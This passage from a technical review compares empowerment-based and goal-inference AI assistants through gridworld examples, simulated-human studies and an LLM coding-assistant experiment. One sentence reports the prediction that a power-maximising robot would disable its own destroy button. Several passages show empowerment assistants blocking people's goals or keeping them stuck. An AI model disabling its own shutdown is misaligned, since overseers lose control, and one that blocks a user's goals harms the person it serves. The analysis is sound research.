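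Neither the building game study nor the Tetris study includes an empowerment assistant, so neither compares the two approaches. The building game would probably be a poor setting for an empowerment assistant, because the human can already reach the building site and has unlimited blocks, so the assistant could add little control. Much of the work is placing blocks, which an assistant can predict if it has a good guess about the house.

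## Environments where more control does not help with any goal

In the block-moving task, any cell could be the human's goal, so every cell the assistant makes reachable might be the one the human wants. Most real places also contain many things that people could change but don't care about. In an early example of this problem from Klyubin and colleagues, standing next to a pushable box raised an agent's empowerment whether or not anyone cared where the box ended up.

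Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the same point with the example of cleaning, where people care whether a room is clean but not where each dust particle is. They prove that an assistant can maximise a person's empowerment by giving them control over such details while making all of the person's goals unattainable.

In the example below, the extra control is irrelevant, whereas a person whose goal is inside a tunnel has to give up some control to reach it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* mentions a real-life case of that conflict: having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant should not try to stop them from having the child.

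### Four rooms and seven switches

The human stands in a hall that leads to four rooms, each a possible goal. The hall also has seven switches that don't affect any goal. At each of three steps, the human can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. After entering a room, the human stays there. The assistant can either make the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and disable the switches.

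If the switches work, the human can either flip one of the seven or change nothing at every step, which gives eight distinguishable options. (Trying to enter a blocked room has the same effect as waiting.) Three steps therefore allow $8^3 = 512$ different trajectories, and empowerment is $3 \times \log_2 8 = 9$ bits.

If the rooms are open, the human can enter any of the four at step 1, 2 or 3, which gives 12 trajectories. Staying in the hall throughout is the thirteenth, so empowerment is $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits.

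| | Switches work | Rooms open |
|---|---|---|
| Different trajectories | 512 (9 bits) | 13 (3.70 bits) |
| Different end states | 64 (6 bits) | 5 (2.32 bits) |
| Goals the human can attain | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

An empowerment assistant therefore blocks the rooms. The older definition of empowerment, which counts end states, leads to the same choice. In three steps, the human can change any set of up to three switches, which gives $1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64$ possible boards, while the rooms give only five end states, the four rooms and the hall.

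The switches score so highly partly because the human can use them again at every step but can enter a room only once. With $N$ rooms, $m$ switches and $T$ steps, the switches score $T\log_2(m+1)$ and the rooms score $\log_2(NT+1)$. The switches always score higher if they outnumber the rooms, and the gap grows without limit as switches or steps are added. Over three steps, even two switches score higher than four rooms, by 4.75 bits to 3.70.

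The example depends on the assistant having to choose between opening the rooms and leaving the switches working. If it could do both, the human's empowerment would be higher still, at about 10.3 bits, assuming the switches also worked from inside the rooms. But opening the rooms would add only 1.3 bits to the 9 that the switches provide. An assistant with limited time and many irrelevant things to unlock could leave the rooms until last.

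A designer could also leave the switches out of the state, so that flipping them no longer counts as an outcome. This solves the problem here, but only because the designer already knows that nobody cares about the switches. An empowerment assistant is supposed to work without that knowledge.

### How often the scores agree in random environments

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built this example to prove a point, so it can't show how far empowerment and goals diverge in ordinary environments. They also ran a simulation to compare empowerment with two other scores.

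Goal revelation is the mutual information between the human's goal and the states that follow. In the example, it is 2 bits when the rooms are open, because the room the human enters shows which of four equally likely goals they had. It is zero when only the switches work and the human keeps trying to enter the room they want, because the state never changes.

The other score is a floor under goal revelation, calculated from how well the human could attain each goal. Imagine an observer who guesses that people wanted whichever goal they attained. If people usually succeed, the guess is usually right, so the outcome must carry a good deal of information about the goal. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely goals, no outcome satisfies two of them, and people attain the goal they pursue with average probability $c$, where $c$ is at least $1/N$. Goal revelation is then at least

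$$\log_2 N - h(c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(c)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $c$. With four goals and a 90% success rate, the floor is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2.

The floor is never higher than goal revelation, which is never higher than empowerment. Being able to attain many goals therefore requires at least a certain amount of empowerment, but a lot of empowerment does not guarantee that a person can attain any goal.

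The simulation covers 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the human has eight actions. Each action leads to one of five outcomes, with randomly drawn probabilities. Any of the five outcomes can be the human's goal, and the human takes the action most likely to achieve that goal. Within each environment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked the 50 states by each score and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

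| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.619 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.581 | not reported |

A rank correlation of 0.751 means the two scores put about 88% of all pairs of states in the same order. For empowerment and the floor, which depends on attainment, the share is about 79%.

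Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the 57.8% agreement to a coin flip, which understates it, because two unrelated scores would be highest in the same state out of 50 only 2% of the time. The disagreements also tend to be small, since the state with the highest goal revelation is, on average, at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment. But the rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation falls as environments grow, from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

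Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this set-up favourable to agreement, for two reasons. Every outcome is somebody's possible goal, so the environments contain nothing like the switches. Trying for one outcome also never reliably produces another, as it would on a control panel with swapped labels. Either irrelevant controls or this kind of miswiring could reduce the agreement to zero. The simulation therefore shows that the scores diverge somewhat even without these problems, but not how much irrelevant controls reduce agreement in a typical environment. A natural next test would be to make only some of the outcomes possible goals and vary how many.

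### Counting attainable goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper proposes a measure of power that ignores irrelevant control. The designer supplies a family of goals that people might have. For each goal $g$, the assistant calculates the probability $V(s,g)$ that the human would attain it from state $s$ if they pursued it. The human's power is

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

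Reliable options count for more because the exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1. With $\zeta = 2$, as in their experiment, a person who is certain to attain whichever of two goals they choose has 1 bit of power. A person with a 50% chance of attaining any of four goals has 0 bits, because $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$ and $\log_2 1 = 0$.

In the switch example, opening the rooms gives the human $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the rooms are blocked, every probability is zero, so the logarithm of their sum is minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham avoid infinite values by requiring that every possible course of events fulfils at least one goal. If staying in the hall also counts as a goal, the scores are 2.32 bits with the rooms open and 0 bits with them blocked. The assistant opens the rooms in both versions.

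Heitzig and Potham's experiment with the key and the locked door does not test this advantage. Every open cell in that gridworld was a possible goal, so unlocking the door increased both the number of attainable goals and the number of reachable cells. An empowerment assistant would have had the same reason to unlock it. Heitzig and Potham did not compare their assistant with an empowerment assistant.

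The mathematical analysis of simpler situations shows more of a difference. Suppose a robot can offer any number of options, each leading to a different goal, to a noisily rational person who is seven times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. With $\zeta = 2$, the robot offers about six options, because with more, the person would make too many mistakes for the extra choice to be worthwhile. An empowerment assistant would offer as many as possible, because channel capacity does not account for the person's mistakes.

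The robot may also ask people to confirm a command. In the 2026 version of the analysis, Heitzig and Potham consider a person who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and slightly prefers to get their way sooner. If the robot obeys at once, the person's chance of getting what they want, discounted for delay, is 0.891. The robot asks for confirmation once, because one request raises this value to 0.964 and a second lowers it to 0.958.

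A less welcome prediction is that a robot with a pause button and a destroy button would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently deprive people of its help.

### What a goal-attainment measure requires

Like goal inference, this measure needs a list of possible goals. It also needs a model of how the human would pursue each one, including their mistakes, and a model of the world to calculate the results. Empowerment as a channel capacity needs only the world model, and ESR can learn from experience instead. A robot that uses this measure tries to keep every goal on the list attainable, so unlike a goal-inference assistant, it does not have to work out which goal the person has and cannot act on a wrong guess.

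Goal attainment solves the problem only if the list of goals reflects what people care about. If the designer omits one of the four rooms, the robot's score does not fall when it blocks that room. If the list includes every arrangement of the switches, the measure again rewards control over them. The 2026 paper warns that the choice of goals can distort the measure, for instance when the list divides one goal into many more variations than another. It considers avoiding the choice by making every possible state a goal. In the switch example, the human could then attain 64 goals with the switches working and 5 with the rooms open, so the robot would block the rooms.

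Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot may be able to manipulate its own list of goals. They also stress that errors in the model of the human carry over to the result, so the floor applies to real people only as far as the model describes them accurately.

### Whether effective empowerment avoids the switches

Defenders of ESR could reply that it estimates effective empowerment, which depends on what the human actually does, so switches that nobody flips should not count.

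The reply works for a single-minded human. Suppose the human wants one of the four rooms, chosen at random in each episode, and always tries to enter it. If the assistant has blocked the rooms, effective empowerment is zero because none of the human's actions has any effect. If the rooms are open, it is 2 bits because the human's first action determines which room they end up in. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment therefore opens the rooms without needing a list of goals.

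The reply fails if the human always wants the same room, because an action that never varies carries no information. Both choices then score zero, so the assistant has no reason to open the rooms.

Random behaviour causes a different problem, because effective empowerment also counts influence unrelated to a goal. Suppose the human usually tries to enter the room they want, but sometimes picks one of the 12 actions at random. The table shows the influence of their actions summed over three steps, as in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version of effective empowerment.

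| Share of random choices | Switches work | Rooms open |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 20% | 2.54 bits | 2.65 bits |
| 30% | 3.48 bits | 2.88 bits |
| 100% | 7.85 bits | 3.35 bits |

With three steps, blocking the rooms becomes the better choice at about 21%. With 20 steps, less than 2% is enough. A human who enters a room can no longer influence anything, while one who can't get in still flips a switch occasionally, and every flip adds to the total. ESR discounts later steps and looks a random distance ahead, so its thresholds would be different, but it also counts accidental flips.

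People may also change their behaviour when they find the rooms blocked. If someone tries a door once and then flips a random switch at each of the two remaining steps, perhaps hoping to open something, the switches score $2 \times \log_2 7 = 5.61$ bits. The assistant would then score higher by keeping this person stuck than by letting them into the room they want.

ESR's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that people's rewards are spread evenly over all states, including every arrangement of the switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues did not train any assistants on their example, so what ESR would learn there is unknown. It would depend heavily on whether the simulated human keeps trying the doors or starts playing with the switches.

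## How the simulated humans were built and why it matters

In the example with the switches, the assistant's best choice depended on whether the human kept trying the doors or started flipping switches. For every test with a simulated human, a programmer has to decide what the human does when it is stuck, how often it makes mistakes and whether it pays attention to the assistant. Each decision can help one assistant design and hurt another.

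### Five stand-ins compared

| Simulated human | What it knows | Does it adapt to the assistant? | How random is it? | Which assistant it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy walker (block-moving task) | Its goal and the open cells around it | No; it waits if no step brings it closer | Hardly at all | Empowerment, because waiting reveals nothing about the goal |
| Degraded pilots (Lunar Lander) | The landing site, though the Noop pilot ignores it | No | From not at all (Noop) to a wrong action 30% of the time (Noisy) | Goal inference for the Laggy pilot, a steadier craft for the Noisy one |
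| Leader trained by reinforcement learning, then frozen | How to earn its own reward | No | Depends on how much exploration remains after training | Unclear, because no goal-inference assistant took part |
| Cook cloned from recorded play | What people did in similar situations | It reacts to the assistant's position but learns nothing | Moderately; its actions vary as people's did | Effective empowerment, and any assistant that stays out of its way |
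| Path-planning program (Disempower-Grid) | The map and both people's goals | No | Hardly at all | Goal inference, because every step is informative |

None of the five simulated humans learns from experience with the assistant. The cloned cook may walk around an assistant that is in its way, but it will never change its habits because the assistant is often in the way. Myers and colleagues write that their experiments will include a human who learns alongside the assistant, but they report no separate results for one. Their theorem assumes a human who already knows how the assistant behaves, so it covers people who have fully adapted, unlike the cook in the experiment.

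A simulated human who can't adapt may also make an assistant look worse than it would be in practice. In one layout that Yang and colleagues examined, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode, while the bystander kept trying to walk there. A real person would have asked the assistant to move. Yang and colleagues leave it to future work to simulate bystanders who respond to such treatment.

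Franzmeyer and colleagues did not compare their helper with inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward from someone's behaviour. These methods need demonstrations by an expert leader, and the leader's best behaviour depends on a helper that nobody has trained yet. This is a fair objection to learning from demonstrations in advance, but it doesn't apply to an assistant that updates its probabilities while it watches the leader act. Such an assistant would have been a useful comparison.

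### A human who waits and a human who never hesitates

Du and colleagues note that the greedy walker gives the assistant no further evidence about its goal while it waits beside a block. Suppose the walker pushed against the block instead, toward its goal with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. If the goal is equally likely to lie in any of the four directions, each push carries 0.64 bits about the goal, and two pushes in the same direction make it 94% likely that the goal lies that way.

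Having the simulated human push on a block it wants moved would help the goal-inference assistant a good deal. It would not give ESR anything new to measure, because the block would not move. The pushing would have no effect on where the human ends up, so effective empowerment would stay at zero. The change would also make the simulated human more realistic, since people who want something moved tend to push it, point at it or ask.

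The path-planning program has the opposite effect. Suppose all four directions are open and the goal again lies in one of them. The table shows what one step is worth to each kind of assistant as the human becomes more decisive. Effective empowerment appears twice because its result depends on whether the state includes the human's goal.

| Probability of the best step | Information about the goal | Effective empowerment, goal in the state | Effective empowerment, goal not in the state |
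|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (random) | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.64 bits | 1.36 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.97 | 1.76 bits | 0.24 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.997 | 1.97 bits | 0.03 bits | 2 bits |

The information about the goal and the effective empowerment with the goal in the state always add up to 2 bits, the total uncertainty about the step. A goal-inference assistant can use the part explained by the goal as evidence, and only the remainder counts as the human's influence. A perfectly competent human is therefore ideal for goal inference but has almost no effective empowerment when the state includes the goal.

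The cloned cook gives ESR more varied behavior to work from, but some of that variety may be artificial because one clone imitates several people. If half of them turn left at the counter and half turn right, the clone turns either way at random, and its effective empowerment then includes a difference between people as if it were one person's choice.

An assistant's model of the human may also differ from the simulated human it meets. In Disempower-Grid, the empowerment assistant's reward is calculated as if the two planners moved at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that this gives the assistant less reason to freeze the bystander, because random movement is already expected and doesn't count as interference. This explanation seems incomplete, because a bystander who moves at random still gets in the user's way, and freezing the bystander would prevent that.

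### Cooks that trained with copies of themselves

The clearest early evidence that the choice of partner changes results comes from Carroll and colleagues. They trained some of their Overcooked cooks by self-play, in which a program practises with copies of itself. Two copies cooked very well together, but when a cloned human replaced one of them, the score fell so far that the remaining copy struggled to match a cook that simply imitated people. The scores are averages over 100 games with each of five training runs.

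Self-play had worked well for competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistakes help the program. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistakes lose it points, especially when it hasn't prepared for them. The paper illustrates this with a small example. In the competitive game, the program plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks the option that earns 8 points if its partner also plays well, but they get 1 because the partner makes a mistake.

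Even clones of similar people can differ enough to affect an assistant's performance. Carroll and colleagues split about 16 recordings for each kitchen into two sets and cloned one human from each set. They attribute the gap between their clone-trained assistant and the "gold standard" one to differences between the two clones.

Assistants that plan ahead were even more sensitive. A planner scored higher when it knew the simulated human's exact policy, but it could do much worse when it relied on the other clone, because it and the simulated human got stuck. A goal-inference assistant that plans with a detailed model of the human runs the same risk.

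The self-play cooks' disadvantage was smaller with real people. The clone predicted real people much less accurately than it predicted the other clone, which probably reduced the benefit of training with it. People may also have adapted to the self-play cooks, which clones cannot do.

### Habits and preferences

The noisily rational human makes each mistake independently of the last. If it takes the long way round a counter with probability 0.3, that probability is still 0.3 after ten long trips in a row. Real cooks may go the long way every time. Laidlaw and Dragan, whose cloned cook ESR assisted, call this systematic suboptimality. Their model of people assigns a probability to each whole policy instead of each action, and updates those probabilities as someone plays. If 30% of people always take the long way and the others never do, one trip is enough to predict the next with certainty.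 They found the model about as good as behaviour cloning for predicting people and for collaboration, with far less human data.

Habits can mislead a goal-inference assistant, because someone who always goes round to the left may seem to want something on the left. ESR can't make this mistake because it doesn't interpret behaviour. But a fixed habit carries no information about the future, so ESR gets no reward for helping someone act on it.

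People also have preferences that the score leaves out. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues represent these as hidden rewards. They train simulated cooks with different preferences, such as one rewarded for picking up tomatoes, and add others rewarded only for the score. They then train an assistant with all of them. They prove that some hidden reward can account for any fixed way of playing, but the proof doesn't cover people who adapt.

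The table compares this assistant with three others whose practice partners all pursued the score. It gives points per game for several kinds of partner. Counter Circuit is a ring-shaped kitchen where cooks can save time by passing onions across the middle. The other two kitchens have tomatoes as well as onions.

| Kitchen and partner | Best of the three other assistants | Assistant trained with biased partners |
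|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit, cloned human | 110 | 107 |
| Counter Circuit, program that leaves onions on the counters | 89 | 108 |
| Counter Circuit, program that leaves dishes on the counters | 57 | 79 |
| Distant Tomato, program that only puts tomatoes in pots | 23 | 278 |
| Distant Tomato, people who preferred onions | 344 | 340 |
| Many Orders, program that only puts tomatoes in pots | 283 | 318 |
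| Many Orders, people | 324 | 383 |

In Counter Circuit, training an assistant with biased partners appeared to make no difference when it was tested with a cloned human. With real people in the same kitchen, that assistant scored significantly higher than the other three. Yu and colleagues compared recordings of the clones and of people and found that the clones covered only a narrow part of what people do. In two simpler kitchens, the clones were a better guide to results with people, since the four assistants' scores differed little with either.

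The programs with fixed preferences did reveal the difference in Counter Circuit, but they can exaggerate it. The tomato program never gives up on tomatoes, so it makes the new assistant look twelve times as good as its rivals. People are more flexible, and Yu and colleagues point out that a person trying to score highly may adapt to the assistant's strategy, which would hide some of its faults. In an earlier stage of the study, participants could play however they liked and then ranked the assistants by how much they helped. They clearly preferred the one trained with biased partners. The study had 60 participants, but only 12 for each kitchen.

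In Coordination Ring, the cloned human scored about 160 points with the best of Yu and colleagues' assistants, while a cloned human scored 8.4 with ESR. These scores aren't directly comparable because the setups differed. Yu and colleagues trained their assistants on the soup reward and used Carroll and colleagues' original clones, with the rule for getting unstuck. ESR ran in a different version of the game, probably without that rule. Testing ESR with the original clones would show how much of the gap is due to the simulated human.

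The Laggy pilot in Lunar Lander was similarly misleading, because it gained nothing from the empowerment bonus that helped real people. Results from simulated and real partners can also agree closely, as they did for the household assistant in *MindZero*.

### An assistant that leaves decisions to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies empowerment to writing code and tests it with both kinds of human. Ellis, Myers and colleagues wanted to fix a common annoyance with coding assistants. The assistant writes a long block of code, and the programmer accepts it, then has to find and correct the one wrong assumption. Their assistant is meant to write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

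To train it, they take a finished program, cut it at a random point and look at what comes next. A language model $\hat{\pi}$ estimates how predictable the next $i$ tokens (words or parts of words) are from the text so far. The method keeps the longest continuation for which

$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta,$$

and the assistant learns to write exactly that much. In the simulations, $\eta$ is 0.32, so the continuation as a whole must have a probability above 0.80. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. Together, the first four have a probability of 0.83, but adding the fifth lowers it to 0.41. The assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

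The model that estimates the probabilities isn't given the programmer's problem, so code that depends on its details is harder for the model to predict. This tends to leave that code to the programmer.

A programmer who no longer has to type predictable text loses almost no influence over the program, but unpredictable text isn't always important. A variable's name can be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does, yet this method treats it as a decision worth leaving to the programmer. Control over the name, like control over the switches in the hall, may not matter to anyone.

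### The simulated programmer

The main simulated programmer is Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters. It receives the full problem. At each turn it comments on the assistant's suggestion, accepts or rejects it, and adds up to 10 tokens of its own. It has at most 50 turns and can't change anything already in the program. Ellis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Llama 3.3, as the programmer. For 554 competition problems, the table shows how often the finished program passed every test.

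| Programmer | Assistant's underlying model | Trained on predictable text | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 17.4% |

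The new assistant has the highest success rate in every row. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the detailed results don't reproduce that figure. The average improvement over the baseline trained on the next 20 tokens is 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. Only one of the six pairings, at 191%, comes close to 192%.

The results depended considerably on which model simulated the programmer. With Qwen3 8B as its underlying model, the new assistant beat the strongest baseline by 7.7 percentage points when Gemma was the programmer and by 2.0 points when Llama was. Chance could easily explain the smaller lead. Gemma accepted 63–67% of the new assistant's suggestions, a higher rate than for any other assistant. Llama accepted 32–49% of them, but 54–60% of the suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens.

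Two features of the simulation probably favour a cautious assistant. Because the programmer can't delete anything, accepting one wrong line can ruin the whole program. The assistant also learned from solutions by the same model that later played the programmer, so it had unusually good information about what this programmer would type. Of the baselines, only the fine-tuned ones shared this advantage. There are also no results for the programmer working alone, so it is unclear whether the weaker assistants helped at all.

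### Eighteen programmers

Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to solve one of two Python problems. Each person worked for 25 minutes without help, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, the new one and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

| | New assistant | Untrained assistant |
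|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the new assistant more ($p = 0.015$). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but this result could well be due to chance ($p = 0.24$).

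The other measures are less clear than they look. The new assistant's acceptance rate was 31% higher, but it made far fewer suggestions, so people accepted fewer in total, about 17 against 21 from the untrained one. The reported p-value for the higher rate ($p = 0.0002$) is about what a test would give if all the suggestions were independent. They came from sessions with only 18 people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. People deleted 26% less text per accepted suggestion with the new assistant, but its suggestions were also 47% shorter. As a share of the average suggestion's length, they deleted more, 22% against 16%, though accepted suggestions may not have been of average length.

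The simulation and the user study both favour the new assistant, but the simulation counts solved problems, while the study reports no success rate for its participants. When the assistant used the same underlying model, Gemma accepted 67% of the new assistant's suggestions and people accepted 8%. Gemma was told to accept anything that helped and introduced no bugs, even if it was incomplete, whereas a person who is typing can ignore a suggestion without considering it.

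The assistants also differed. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues raised $\eta$ from 0.32 to 4 for the human participants, which lowers the required probability from 0.80 to about 0.06. An assistant with that setting can write past three 50/50 choices in a row before it stops, so it made some decisions that the simulated version would have left to the programmer. People liked this assistant, but that is weak evidence for the stricter rule used in the simulations.

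None of the baselines infers the programmer's goal explicitly, either by keeping probabilities over what the program is for or by asking. They guess at the goal implicitly, as any language model does when it continues a text, and the assistants are prompted to try to infer it. The experiments therefore compare ways of deciding how much to write. A coding assistant that inferred goals explicitly could use the same rule for when to stop.

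## Ways of combining goal inference with empowerment

In the block-moving task, goal inference worked better than empowerment when the goal set was short and correct, and worse otherwise. An assistant that used both might get the advantages of each. Du and colleagues suggested combining them in 2020 but left it to future work. As of December 2026, no known study has tested an assistant that keeps explicit probabilities over goals and also values the human's empowerment. The closest is Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander copilot, which had an empowerment bonus but inferred the landing site only implicitly.

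Any such assistant needs two quantities for each action $a$ that it could take. One is the expected goal value,

$$U(a) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(s,a),$$

where $b(g)$ is the assistant's probability for goal $g$, and $Q_g(s,a)$ is how well things would turn out for someone with that goal. The other is $\mathcal{E}(a)$, the empowerment the human would have after the action. The table lists four ways to combine them.

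| Rule | What the assistant does | What else the designer must supply | Who has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Maximises $U(a) + c\,\mathcal{E}(a)$ | The coefficient $c$ | Du and colleagues, with implicit goal inference only |
| Uncertainty-dependent weight | The same, but $c$ grows with uncertainty about the goal | A maximum weight and a reliable measure of uncertainty | Nobody |
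| Switch | Maximises $U(a)$, or $\mathcal{E}(a)$ while the human is stuck | A test for being stuck | Nobody |
| Floor | Maximises $U(a)$ among actions with $\mathcal{E}(a) \geq \mathcal{E}_{\min}$ | The floor, and accurate empowerment values | Nobody |

Expected value and empowerment overlap. Javdani and colleagues point out that an assistant which maximises expected value under uncertainty already favours actions that help with many goals. Suppose every cell of a board is equally likely to be the goal, and reaching it within the horizon is worth 1. Then the expected value $U$ is the fraction of cells that are reachable. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells, so both rank the actions identically. Adding an empowerment term changes the assistant's decisions here only if the assistant considers some goals likelier than others or leaves some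 out.

### One coefficient for every state

In this invented example, reaching the goal is worth 1, and the assistant's goal set doesn't include the human's goal. A block sits on the goal cell, which is also the entrance to an alcove. Moving the block would double the number of cells the human can reach, adding 1 bit of empowerment. It would also lower expected goal value by 0.02, because the assistant could have used that step to pursue the goals it knows about. An assistant that maximizes the weighted sum, expected goal value plus $c$ times empowerment, therefore moves the block only if $c > 0.02$.

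In another state, the human wants to enter a side room that is on the assistant's list. The assistant can open it only by sliding a block across another doorway, which halves the number of cells the human can reach. Opening the room raises goal value by 0.3 and lowers empowerment by 1 bit, so the assistant does it only if $c < 0.3$. Any coefficient between 0.02 and 0.3 produces the right action in both states.

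If the covered goal is instead on an open floor where the human can already reach 25 other cells, moving the block adds just one, which is worth $\log_2(26/25) = 0.057$ bits. If the penalty for the move is still 0.02, the coefficient must exceed 0.35 for the assistant to move the block. But an assistant with a coefficient that large would not open the side room, so no fixed coefficient works in all three states.

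The logarithm causes this problem. One more reachable cell adds a bit of empowerment for someone who has only one and almost nothing for someone who has 25, but if that cell is the goal, it matters equally to both. Rewarding the number of reachable cells instead would help, as long as opening the side room removed fewer than 15 cells from the human's reach. A coefficient sweep like the one for Lunar Lander, where too large a value made the copilot hover, can only find the best compromise for the states encountered in testing.

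### A weight that follows uncertainty

An assistant could rely on empowerment while it is unsure of the goal and on inference once it knows better. A simple version uses the entropy of its probabilities over $N$ listed goals:

$$c(b) = c_{\max}\,\frac{H(b)}{\log_2 N}.$$

This example has two listed goals and $c_{\max} = 0.4$. As before, each step the human takes has probability 0.7 under the goal it points towards and 0.1 under the other. In the table, the gains and costs of the three invented states stay fixed while the assistant watches the human walk. In the side-room state, the favoured goal is the human's actual goal. In the other two, the human is heading for the goal missing from the list, and a listed goal lies in the same direction.

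| Steps seen | Probability of the favoured goal | Weight | Clears the alcove? | Clears the goal on the open floor? | Opens the side room? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.22 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.057 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.011 | no | no | yes |

The rule works well when the assistant is right to be confident, but when it is confident and wrong, the empowerment term loses its weight just when the human needs it. After three misleading steps, this assistant behaves almost like pure goal inference and leaves the block on the goal in both states.

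Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) show in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* how easily a robot can become confident in the wrong goal. They moved a simulated robot arm straight towards a goal that was missing from the robot's list of possible goals. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, because the calculation compares the listed goals only with each other. If the robot had taken control in proportion to that probability, the user would have had no control left.

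Their remedy is to estimate separately how well the favoured goal explains the user's movements:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{tk}{2(\lambda + \Delta)}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of time steps, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the robot moves, $\Delta$ is how much more the user's path costs than the best path to that goal, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The user's share of control is $\min(1, 1/\hat\beta)$. With $tk = 20$ and $\lambda = 1$, a path that costs 1 more than the best gives $\hat\beta = 5$ and leaves the user 20% of the control. A path that costs 19 more gives $\hat\beta = 0.5$ and leaves the user full control.

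Eleven people tried this method with the simulated arm. When their goal was not on the robot's list, they needed significantly less effort and kept significantly closer to the intended path than with a standard assistant, which takes over as the arm nears the predicted goal. They did about as well as with no help. When their goal was on the list, the new method was no worse than the standard one. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very clumsy user with a listed goal can look like someone with an unlisted one.

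An empowerment weight could use the same signal and grow when no listed goal fits, though nobody has tried this. Alternatively, the assistant could use the inference method from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), which estimates the goal and the fit jointly and is meant to leave the probabilities nearly even when no listed goal fits. The entropy-based weight would then rise without any change to the rule. Neither idea would help in the table, because the human's path fits a listed goal perfectly until the human stops at the block.

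A cruder fix is to limit how sure the assistant can become. Fu and colleagues, for example, cap each goal's probability at 0.95. With that cap, the weight in the table would never fall below 0.11, so the assistant would always clear the alcove, but it still wouldn't clear the goal on the open floor.

### Switching when the human is stuck

Du and colleagues proposed that the assistant switch to empowerment when the human waits beside a covered goal. This switch needs no exchange rate between goal value and bits. In the invented example, the assistant helps the human into the side room regardless of the lost bit. When the human stops beside a covered goal, the assistant maximises empowerment alone, so it moves the block even if that adds only 0.057 bits, provided no other move adds more.

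The hard part is to recognise that the human is stuck. Lack of movement is a poor test by itself, since a cook may just be waiting for the soup. The assistant could instead check whether its probabilities have stopped changing:

$$\sum_g |b_t(g) - b_{t-1}(g)| < \varepsilon.$$

But they also stop changing when the assistant has found the right goal. With the numbers in the table and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the assistant would decide at the fourth step that the human was stuck, even if the human was walking straight to a listed goal. Requiring both signs at once would avoid this mistake.

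*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) notes that when a vision-language model (one that interprets images and text) ranks a user's likely intentions, the top-ranked intention often changes back and forth. An assistant that waits for the ranking to settle before switching to empowerment may never switch.

A hybrid assistant can also switch back to goal inference too soon. Once the block is off the goal, goal inference may lead the assistant to put it back for the same reason as before. The simulated human steps into the open cell at once, but a slower person might find it covered again. The assistant should stay with empowerment at least until the human has moved. Even then, switching can fail if the human is waiting outside a blocked tunnel, since an assistant that looks far ahead may prefer to keep the tunnel closed.

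### Goal-directed help above a floor

Heitzig and Potham (2026) mention that a robot could pursue another objective provided that long-term human power does not decrease, or does not fall below its starting value. They warn that this constraint may leave the robot with no permitted action. They analyse only robots that maximise this power directly.

A floor on empowerment gives the wrong action in all three states of the invented example. If the floor is the human's current level, the assistant can leave both covered goals as they are, because doing nothing takes no options away. It also can't open the side room, because that would lower empowerment slightly.

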